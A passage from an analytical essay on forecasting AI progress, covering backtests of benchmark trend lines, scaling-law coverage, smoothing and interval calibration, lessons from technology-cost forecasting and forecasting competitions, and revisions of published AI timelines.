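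Epoch also chose its categories with hindsight, testing the split that everyone knew by 2026 had mattered. An analyst in mid-2024 could have separated models that accept images from those that don't, or open-weight models from closed ones. Most such splits would have made the forecasts worse by leaving fewer results to fit each trend line. Forecasting with Epoch's split also requires knowing which group the next record will belong to. This looks easier than it was because every record that Ho and colleagues found after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

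The line that can bend once is closer to what a forecaster could have done at the time, because it locates the bend from the scores themselves. It bends only if the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters. But methods that detect bends also find false ones. Ho and colleagues tested their own bend detector on simulated data. When the pace doubled, it usually detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. When the pace was steady, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

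Real benchmark history contains few periods in which a bend-finding method could raise a false alarm. The record since 2023 has one large acceleration and no long steady period after it, so in a backtest a method gains from detecting bends readily and loses little from false alarms. If flexible methods score better on this record, that is partly because there was an acceleration.

Picking the curve with the lowest measured error also makes that curve look more accurate than it is. Suppose eight curves are equally accurate, and chance moves each one's measured error up or down independently. The lowest measured error will on average be 1.4 standard deviations below the true value. The effect is smaller in a real test because the curves make similar errors. If the correlation between their measured errors is 0.9, the lowest will on average be about 0.45 standard deviations too low.

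A stricter test would include the choice of curve in the method. At each cutoff, the forecaster would pick the curve that had predicted best so far and score only that curve on the next results. Whoever chose the candidate curves would still know the later results, unless they had listed the curves before those results came out. The test should also use the scores published at the time, since today's ECI values for 2024 models incorporate later information.

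### A compute law tested on later models

The best evidence both for and against a fixed scaling law comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Zhang, Jin and colleagues asked how high scores can go for a given amount of pretraining compute. Let $z$ be the base-10 logarithm of compute. For each of six benchmarks they fitted a curve,

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a+\beta z), \qquad \beta \ge 0,$$

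intended to have 98% of models at each level of compute below it. They avoided the maximum score, partly because one freak result can determine it. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

The fit uses a smoothed version of the pinball loss, a proper score for percentiles. The loss is $0.98\,r$ for a model that scores $r$ above the curve and $0.02\,r$ for one that scores $r$ below it. This 49-fold difference pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

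Zhang and colleagues divided thousands of open-weight models from a public leaderboard into four periods: one up to June 2024, then each of the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a curve to the models in each of the first three periods and tested it on models from the next.

Coverage stayed within two percentage points of the 98% target on BBH, GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU-Pro and MUSR (reasoning about short stories). On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, too many newer models scored above the old curve, especially in the earliest test. The same problem was milder on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

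A two-point coverage error is larger than it seems when the target is 98%. Only 2% of models should be above the curve, so coverage of 96% means twice as many are. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so an error in the other direction can't exceed two points. Averaged over all the tests, the sigmoid's coverage error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute, and its pinball loss was 21% lower. A more flexible curve than the sigmoid did about equally well on pinball loss and slightly worse on coverage.

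Each of these tests covers forecasts only about three months ahead. To test a longer period, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. Maths was again the main exception, and the best scores there had risen mostly for models with a lot of compute.

A separate analysis by model size found much larger changes. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 98th-percentile score on the maths test rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro from 15% to 52%. Some of this could come from developers training models of the same size on more text, which a curve based on compute would allow for. But scores on several benchmarks in an older version of the leaderboard also jumped between the first two periods, and by the third all of its benchmarks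 had saturated.

So a fixed law forecast fairly well for knowledge and some kinds of reasoning, but badly for maths, where training after pretraining adds a lot. That is a problem for frontier forecasters, because their main indices concentrate on maths and programming. Their task is also harder than this test, because Zhang and colleagues scored the curves only at levels of compute found in both periods, while the next frontier model may well use more compute than any before it. Even a curve that correctly separates the top 2% of open-weight models from the rest doesn't give an interval for the next record score.

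### A forecast that has come due

A research group's February 2025 forecast is one of the few whose target date has passed, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The group tested several ways to predict benchmark scores from release date or compute, some of which first predicted a measure of general ability. In expanding-window tests, the best method had an error of 0.082, or about 8 percentage points. This figure measures the accuracy of the point forecasts, not of the intervals around them.

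The group then forecast that at the start of 2026, simple AI agents would score 54% and the best agents 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still the highest score at the turn of the year and 6 points below the forecast for the best agents. With a minimal agent that could only run shell commands, the same model scored about 74%, 20 points above the forecast for simple agents.

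The researchers had warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from using more computation per answer. It was too low for the simple agents but not for the best ones. They had expected elaborate agent software to add 33 points, and it added about 7. The larger of the two forecast errors was two and a half times the error in the backtest, which had used ordinary language-model benchmarks instead of agent tasks. Two outcomes from one model are too few to establish how good the method was, but they suggest that the error measured on one kind of benchmark may greatly understate the error on another.

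### Smoothing methods on models that don't change

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested more updating methods than anyone else, but on a rather different problem. For each of 19 open-source models, they used its scores on older test items to forecast its score on items from the next year or month. The items came from 12 collections of dated material, such as patents, court cases and medical abstracts. Each forecast used only earlier periods, with at least five years of history for yearly forecasts and twelve months for monthly ones. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points.

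| Method | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Level with a fading slope (damped Holt) | 2.36 | 1.39 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 2.27 | 1.43 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained neural forecaster | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Repeating the latest score beat the historical mean by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. Every time-series method improved on repeating the latest score for monthly forecasts, but only Chronos-2 did so for yearly forecasts, and only slightly.

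Three of these methods are really one Kalman filter with different noise settings. Exponential smoothing updates its estimate of the level by a fixed share of each forecast error:

$$\hat\ell_t = \hat\ell_{t-1} + K\,(y_t - \hat\ell_{t-1})$$

A filter for a drifting level with no slope does exactly this once its gain has settled. If the drift has variance $Q$ per step, the measurement noise has variance $R$ and $\rho = Q/R$, the gain settles at

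$$K = \frac{\sqrt{\rho^2+4\rho}-\rho}{2}$$

With no measurement noise, $K$ is 1 and the filter's forecast is the latest score. With no drift and no prior information, the filter weights all past scores equally, so its forecast is the historical mean. The results of Thomas and colleagues are therefore the closest thing in print to a test of a recursive filter on AI scores, and they support letting the level drift.

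The same formula helps explain why monthly and yearly forecasts rank the methods differently. Suppose the monthly drift variance is a twentieth of the noise variance. The best gain is then 0.2, so a forecaster should move only a fifth of the way to each new score. Averaging twelve months into one score divides the noise variance by 12, while the drift variance between yearly averages is about eight times the monthly figure. The ratio of drift to noise variance rises to about 5 and the best gain to about 0.85, so smoothing becomes nearly the same as copying the latest score.

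Thomas and colleagues also tested 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems collected between May 2023 and April 2025. The latest score had the lowest error, 8.51 points, but the straight line's error was only 0.03 points higher. Chronos-2 had an error of 8.8, exponential smoothing 9.1 and the historical mean 15.5. Only about twelve target months remained after the required year of history, so the order of the leading methods is very weak evidence of which forecasts better.

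The models in these tests stayed the same while the questions changed, so the tests don't measure frontier progress. Two GPT-5.6 models scored higher on questions about newer news articles but lower on newer papers in a scientific citation task. Repeating the latest score works well for a series that wanders like this, but for an index that climbs 14 points a year, the forecast would be 14 points too low after a year. In the table, methods with a slope did no better than plain smoothing, probably because the scores had little lasting trend. On a frontier series, I expect methods with a slope to do better than smoothing.

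There are also fewer independent tests than forecasts, because all 19 models do worse together when a month's questions happen to be hard. When Thomas and colleagues removed the error that the models shared, the latest score's monthly advantage over the historical mean fell from 20% to 3%, and that of Chronos-2 fell from 38% to 23%. They scored only point errors, so we can't tell from the study whether any of the methods estimated its uncertainty accurately.

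### Tests of intervals from other fields

Two simulation studies outside AI forecasting give some idea of how intervals from updating methods can fail. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026) tracks a hidden quantity in simulated software-delivery data, with 90% intervals. Losing a lot of the data did little harm, and the intervals still contained the hidden quantity about 90% of the time. When the measurements became noisier than the model assumed, coverage fell to 83% for the hidden quantity and 75% for future measurements.

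The study also tried methods that adjust the width of the interval after each outcome. One of them, adaptive conformal inference, uses the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the next interval, $\gamma$ a step size, and $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. This raised the coverage of future measurements from 75% to 84%.

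The interval score shows whether the extra width was worth it. For an interval from $l$ to $u$, it is

$$\text{IS} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better, and for a 90% interval, each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. The adaptive intervals improved the score from 2.45 to 2.19. When the noise hadn't changed, though, the ordinary intervals could score better than wider ones with higher coverage.

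*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares classical time-series methods with TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained forecasting model, on nine kinds of simulated series. With 24 observations, the classical methods' 60% and 80% intervals contained too few outcomes. With 96 or more, coverage reached or exceeded the target. Epoch's line for reasoning models is based on only 13 records, so standard intervals for frontier AI forecasts are likely to be too narrow.

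A break in the series instead made the classical 80% intervals too wide. They contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes, because the break raised the estimated variance. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 83% to 89% and were about half as wide. Averaged over all the processes, TimesFM-3's intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes at every series length, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%.

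### How many outcomes a verdict needs

Suppose someone ran the missing test with ten independent outcomes for each method. The table shows how many of the ten would fall inside a forecaster's 90% intervals, depending on how often those intervals contain the outcome in the long run.

| Outcomes inside the interval | True coverage 90% | True coverage 80% | True coverage 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 32% | 62% |
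| 8 | 19% | 30% | 23% |
| 9 | 39% | 27% | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 3% |

A forecaster with calibrated 90% intervals captures seven or fewer of the ten outcomes 7% of the time. An overconfident forecaster, whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, still captures eight or more 38% of the time. Capturing all ten is only about three times as likely for the calibrated forecaster as for one whose intervals contain 80% of outcomes.

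Testing several methods makes a misleading result more likely. If five methods with calibrated 90% intervals were each tested on a separate set of ten independent outcomes, there would be a 30% chance that at least one method's intervals captured seven or fewer. If all five were tested on the same ten outcomes, that chance would be lower because they would tend to miss together, but one unusual model release could make them all look bad.

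It takes roughly 75 independent outcomes to distinguish a calibrated forecaster with 90% coverage from one with 80% coverage, with a 5% chance of wrongly failing the first and an 80% chance of detecting the second. Non-overlapping six-month forecasts produce two outcomes a year, so this would take more than 35 years. Monthly forecasts of the next result would take a little over six years, assuming independent errors and a new result every month.

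Starting a new six-month forecast every month doesn't add much evidence to a backtest, because the forecasts overlap. If unpredictable changes arrive independently each month, two forecasts that start a month apart share five-sixths of their error variance. Between June 2024 and April 2026, 17 monthly starting dates leave six months to check the forecast. Under that assumption, those 17 forecasts provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

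Comparing methods by log score or CRPS uses the data better than counting hits. Scoring every method on the same outcomes also helps, because a lucky or unlucky release affects all the scores and partly cancels out when they are compared. Together, these choices could reveal a large difference between a filter and a refit within a few years. They wouldn't show how either would perform after the next change in training practice, because the public record so far contains only one clear break.

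## What do long records from other technologies and forecasting competitions show?

Other technologies and ordinary business statistics have produced far more data than AI benchmarks have, so researchers can check thousands of past forecasts against what happened. The most useful test of interval width is in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most of the series are only 10 to 40 years long, but pooling them allowed 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

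### Why the errors grow with distance

Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. Farmer and Lafond model it as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the trend and $n_t$ a random shock with variance $K^2$. Shocks are permanent, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. To forecast $h$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add $h$ times the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, $\hat\mu$. They then move the window forward a year and repeat, so this is a refit on a recent window. The forecast error is

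$$y_{t+h} - \hat y_{t+h} = h(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+h} n_i$$

The average of $m$ independent changes has variance $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by $h$ multiplies the variance by $h^2$. The $h$ future shocks add $hK^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up to

$$\text{Var} = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term accounts for future shocks and the second for error in the estimated slope. With five past changes and a forecast three years ahead, the factor is $3 + 9/5 = 4.8$, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is 2.2 times that of one year's shock. When the forecast is more than five years ahead, the second term is larger.

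The forecaster also has to estimate $K$, and an estimate from only five changes ($m = 5$) is poor. Because $K$ is estimated, the errors follow a Student distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. With five changes, a 90% interval has to extend 2.1 estimated standard deviations either way instead of 1.6.

A fixed line with independent noise implies much narrower intervals at long range than a random walk does. A shock lasts one year and the cost then returns to the line, so future shocks don't accumulate. If we knew the slope exactly, a forecast for 20 years ahead would be as certain as one for next year. Estimating the slope adds error, but less than under the random walk, because the estimate quickly becomes precise as data accumulate. With 21 yearly observations, a ten-year interval is 14% wider than a one-year interval under the fixed line and 3.8 times as wide under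 the random walk.

The five half-yearly ECI records from June 2024 to June 2026 show how much this matters for AI. Both models below use only those five scores, and their ranges are 90% intervals.

| Forecast for | Fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 178 ± 8 | 179 ± 13 |
| June 2029 | 209 ± 13 | 211 ± 30 |

The models' central forecasts are nearly the same, but by 2029 the random walk's interval is more than twice as wide. Five data points are too few to tell which model is right.

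### How well the formula worked

For technology costs, the errors did grow with distance at about the rate the random walk implies. But they were too large at every distance. The average squared error was roughly twice what the formula gives, which Farmer and Lafond explain by positive autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They add this to the model as

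$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

and a value of $\theta = 0.63$ matched the errors well at nearly all distances. The pooled errors then also fitted the predicted Student distribution.

That success is partly built in, because they chose 0.63 to match the errors. The average of direct estimates from the separate series was only about 0.25, and the distribution test rejected that value. Still, adjusting one number was enough to match the errors of forecasts for 53 technologies at 20 distances, and it could easily have failed.

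Allowing for autocorrelation has a large effect on the estimated chance of extreme outcomes. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar module prices to estimate the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, and got about 5%. The estimate from the same data falls to about 1% if autocorrelation is ignored.

Farmer and Lafond also tried longer windows, and the errors kept falling up to 16 years, the longest window in their main comparison. This favours keeping old data. The costs had several clear breaks in trend, but these were not big or frequent enough to make old data harmful on average. Their choice of technologies may have contributed to this result. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through the record could not have applied that test.

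### Does knowing the cause help?

A forecaster can extrapolate a technology's cost over time or relate it to a possible driver. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. The formulas included Wright's law and a steady exponential decline over time, labeled Moore's law in the paper. For each date from which they forecast, the researchers refitted every formula to all earlier data.

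Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, closely followed by the exponential trend. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas. A formula by the economist William Nordhaus combined production and time. It fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

Laws based on production and laws based on time forecast about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production rises by the same percentage each year, the two kinds of law give the same forecast. The same should be true of training compute, so a law based on compute can do better than a trend over time only if the growth rate of compute changes and the forecaster knows about the change.

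Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the error formula to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. If $X_i$ is the growth of log cumulative production in year $i$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(h + \frac{\big(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\big)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right)$$

With constant growth this reduces to the earlier formula. If growth has been steady for five years and then doubles, the second term is four times as large, and the factor for a three-year forecast rises from 4.8 to 10.2. A forecast that assumes a surge in compute needs a much wider interval, because it multiplies an uncertain coefficient by a larger number.

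The observed errors were again compatible with the model, after a smaller allowance for autocorrelation. Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict. They warn that their data come from published experience curves, which probably over-represent products that the law fits.

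### What the forecasting competitions found

The M-competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, compare forecasting methods on large collections of mostly business and economic time series. In the first, which used 1,001 series, complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and the ranking of methods depended on how accuracy was measured, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page. The third used 3,003 series and led to similar conclusions, according to the university's *M3 competition* page.

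Exponential smoothing is the best known of the simple methods. The version with a trend corrects its slope $b$ as well as its level $\ell$ by a fixed share of each forecast error $e_t$:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \beta e_t$$

Like smoothing a level alone, this is a state-space forecast in which the Kalman filter's gains have settled at fixed values. Fixed gains suit benchmark results less well because the results arrive irregularly and differ in precision.

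Writing the method this way also gives its intervals. An error now changes the forecast for $j$ steps later by $\alpha + \beta j$ times its size, so the variance $h$ steps ahead is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(\alpha+\beta j)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the one-step variance. Setting both gains to zero gives a constant variance, as for a fixed line with a known slope. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the variance is $h\sigma^2$, as for a random walk with a known slope. If $\beta$ is 0.2 instead, the variance four steps ahead rises from $4\sigma^2$ to about $7\sigma^2$, because the slope can drift as well.

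Damped trends have been among the more accurate simple methods in these competitions. They multiply the slope by a factor $\phi$ below 1 at each step, so the forecast gradually flattens:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t$$

Damping is a reasonable default for sales, which seldom keep growing at their recent pace, but it would be a strong assumption for AI. If growth starts at 14 ECI points a year and is damped by 10% a quarter, the forecast rise over three years is 23 points instead of 42, and the total rise never exceeds 32. A forecaster who adopts damping because it wins competitions is assuming that AI progress will slow as other kinds of data have.

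Combining forecasts has been the most consistently successful approach in forecasting competitions. In the fourth M competition, which used 100,000 series, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) found that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several approaches, most of them statistical. If three methods have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.7, their average has a standard error about 11% lower than each alone. The gain disappears as the correlation approaches 1, and a trend fitted once, a refitted trend and a filter would all miss the same unexpected break. Simple methods don't always win, since the University of Nicosia's page *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* describes a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods as the biggest surprise.

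*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* measured how often observations fell outside the forecasting methods' confidence intervals in the first competition's 1,001 series. The share was close to the theoretical one for the data used to fit the methods, but much higher for later data. This was true of most series, methods and forecast horizons. The scatter of past benchmark scores around a fitted curve is therefore likely to understate the curve's forecast errors.

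Simple methods can produce better intervals. The forecasters whose entry came second in the fourth competition averaged the 95% bounds of three simple methods with equal weights, as *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) describes. One of the three methods repeats the latest value, and another repeats the earlier value from the same season.

### How much old data to keep after a break

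*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all the data from before a break in trend is often a mistake, because the older data reduce the estimate's variance even though they bias it.

Suppose the slope has changed by $\delta$ and the forecaster averages $v_2$ changes from after the break with $v_1$ from before it. The expected squared error of the estimated slope is

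$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\,\delta\right)^2 + \frac{K^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

The first term is the squared bias, which grows with the share of old data, and the second is the variance, which falls as the window gets longer. In this simple case, the best share of old data is $K^2/(2v_2\delta^2)$, if that is below 1. A forecaster should keep more old data when the break is small, the data are noisy or the break is recent.

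Suppose an index starts growing 8 points a year faster, or 2 a quarter, and quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points. Two quarters after this break, a slope estimated only from new data has a typical error of 8.5 points a year. Adding the three quarters before the break reduces the error to 7.2, and adding 20 instead reduces it to 7.7. After two years, new data alone give an error of 4.2. Adding one old quarter barely reduces it, and adding 20 raises it to 6.1.

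This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated the more realistic case 5,000 times for each kind of break. The table shows squared forecast errors for series of 100 observations, relative to the errors from using all the data. Any break comes after observation 75.

| What changed | Only data after the estimated break | Window with the best recent record | Average over many windows |
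|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| One coefficient, slightly | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| One coefficient, a lot | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only the noise, which rose fourfold | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Guarding against a break raised the error by 2% or 3% when there was no break, but cut the squared error by around half after a large one. Averaging forecasts from many windows did best after the small break, which was hard to date. Directly estimating the ideal share of old data to keep usually did slightly worse than discarding all the old data, because the calculation needs the date and size of the break, which can't be determined precisely from the data.

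These results support averaging over several windows instead of using only one when forecasting AI. The exact percentages won't apply to frontier AI, because the simulated series had at least 100 observations, far more than a frontier series has.

### Applying these results to noisy frontier scores

Costs and sales are measured more consistently than AI capability. A kilowatt-hour is the same unit every year, while the tasks in AI benchmarks change every year or two. However, Nagy and colleagues say their data almost certainly contain significant errors, and products also change over time. A television from 1990 is a different product from one made in 1950.

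Measurement noise adds a third source of error to Farmer and Lafond's formula. Their method uses only the first and last values in the window to estimate the slope, and starts the forecast from the last one. If each score has an independent error with variance $R$, and $K^2$ now covers only real shocks, the total becomes

$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right) + R\left[\left(1+\frac{h}{m}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{h}{m}\right)^2 + 1\right]$$

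With $m = 5$ and $h = 3$, the second part is $3.9R$. For time horizons with a measurement error of 0.51 doublings, this part alone gives the forecast error a standard deviation of one doubling, even if progress is perfectly steady.

Noise also reverses one of the lessons from technology costs. In the model with autocorrelation, the best forecast moves by $1+\theta$ times the latest surprise. When $\theta$ is 0.63, it moves by 1.63 times the surprise, because further change in the same direction is probably coming. Random errors in benchmark scores make $\theta$ negative, because a score that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a smaller gain. The best multiplier is then less than 1. Starting a forecast from the latest value, which is sensible for solar module prices, is therefore risky when that value is a single METR result.

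A frontier series also differs from most of the cost and sales series because its points are selected as the best of many noisy measurements. If a record ECI score is 2 points too high by luck, a random walk with $m = 5$ starts 2 points too high and overestimates the slope by 0.4 points per step, so its forecast three steps ahead is 3.2 points too high.

Farmer and Lafond could check their forecast intervals by pooling data from dozens of technologies with largely separate histories. The main AI indices overlap too much to be pooled in this way.

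Other technologies can provide a rough check on how steady AI progress looks. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger yearly shocks. For the fastest technologies, the standard deviation of those shocks was roughly 75% of the yearly trend. The equivalent figure for the five ECI scores is a little under 30%, though the comparison is loose because the ECI isn't a logarithm of cost. AI progress may be steadier, but the four changes between those scores are too few to rule out that progress will be much less steady over the next few years than over the last two.

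## Have AI timelines that are revised regularly been better calibrated?

Nobody can yet measure whether regular revision makes AI timelines better calibrated, because AI hasn't reached any of the main milestones whose dates forecasters keep revising. But forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores a year ahead, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Forecasters usually explain their revisions as well. They may change a date because of new results, a new model of progress or a new judgement about what the milestone requires, and only revising in response to new results resembles what a filter does.

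### Revisions at the AI Futures Project

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published several revisions. The table shows forecasts by two of its members, with median dates for an Automated Coder in the first three rows.

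| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | New METR results, faster doubling time |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new ways to place the milestone |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone | METR's report on Anthropic |

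The December revision, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, and says that modelling changes moved the group's views more than new evidence did. The new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. But that speed-up surprised the group in November 2026, so the biggest revision in the series may have gone in the wrong direction.

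Lifland had also added about a year and a half to the new model's output, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. He had thought a similar adjustment to the old model was right, because his own median of 2030 seemed better than the model's December 2028. By November 2026 he expected an even harder milestone in 2027, so the old model's date was closer to his new view than his earlier median was.

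For comparison, new data alone moved the forecast of Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model earlier. The model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040 when Davidson built it. Growth in compute and algorithmic progress were both faster than expected, and with the later figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

New results mattered more in April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues added three newly tested models and switched to METR's revised tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. If ten doublings remain, Kokotajlo's cut brings the date forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six more months. He lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, but that model was also one of the data points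 behind the shorter doubling time, so he may have counted its performance twice.

In August the AI Futures Project also changed the question it was forecasting. It announced that its forecasts would now assume AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, although some of its forecasters had not included any.

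### A revision based on one report

The November revision came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched this speed-up. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

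When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because most simulations that reached 1.7 in November had accelerated more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

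Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 treats METR's estimate as almost exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Suppose the model gave the AI-driven speed-up a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7 and a median of 1.2, which is a guess. If METR's range is a 90% interval, weighting the model and METR's estimate by their precision gives a speed-up of about 1.4. A forecaster who distrusts the model after such a surprise should move further towards 1.7, but also has reason to doubt the February date, because the simulations behind it come from the same model.

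In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and provides no evidence about whether an automated researcher would soon match experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect. Tadepalli also considers extra compute for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration.

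In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the shorter timelines are a move in the right direction but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also complains that many people waited for METR to confirm the companies' pace, when they should have updated months earlier because the companies were already describing it.

The group also tracks the original scenario without revising it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. This resembles keeping the shape of a curve and re-estimating how fast progress moves along it. The choice of average mattered about as much as the new data. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over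 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

One speed can't describe every part of the scenario, though. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of it.

### Forecasts for 2025 that have come due

Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people, most with no more than a few years' experience in AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Some also gave 80% intervals. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

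| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
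| Revenue of three AI companies, billion dollars a year | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. But there were only five outcomes, and forecasters tended to be right or wrong together on each one, so this is much weaker evidence of calibration than 684 independent forecasts would be.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. About half of that error, on a log scale, came from old data. The survey's starting figure of 4.7 billion dollars used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the total at the end of that year was about 6.4 billion. The other half came from the growth rate. The median forecast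 implied 3.4-fold growth from the old figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold from the newer one.

The survey also provides a small test of updating. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Updating therefore cut the error by about two thirds, despite a slight overreaction, unless different kinds of people answered before and after. Epoch's highest score for o3 was only 18.7%, which may explain some of the overreaction.

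These are mostly forecasts made once, so they can't show whether the same people improve by revising. The AI Digest has opened a second survey for 2026, which will allow a comparison if enough questions and respondents stay the same. Forecasts of distant milestones depend heavily on how the question is worded, so a change in wording between two surveys could easily look like a large change of mind. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

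### Two forecasters who changed direction

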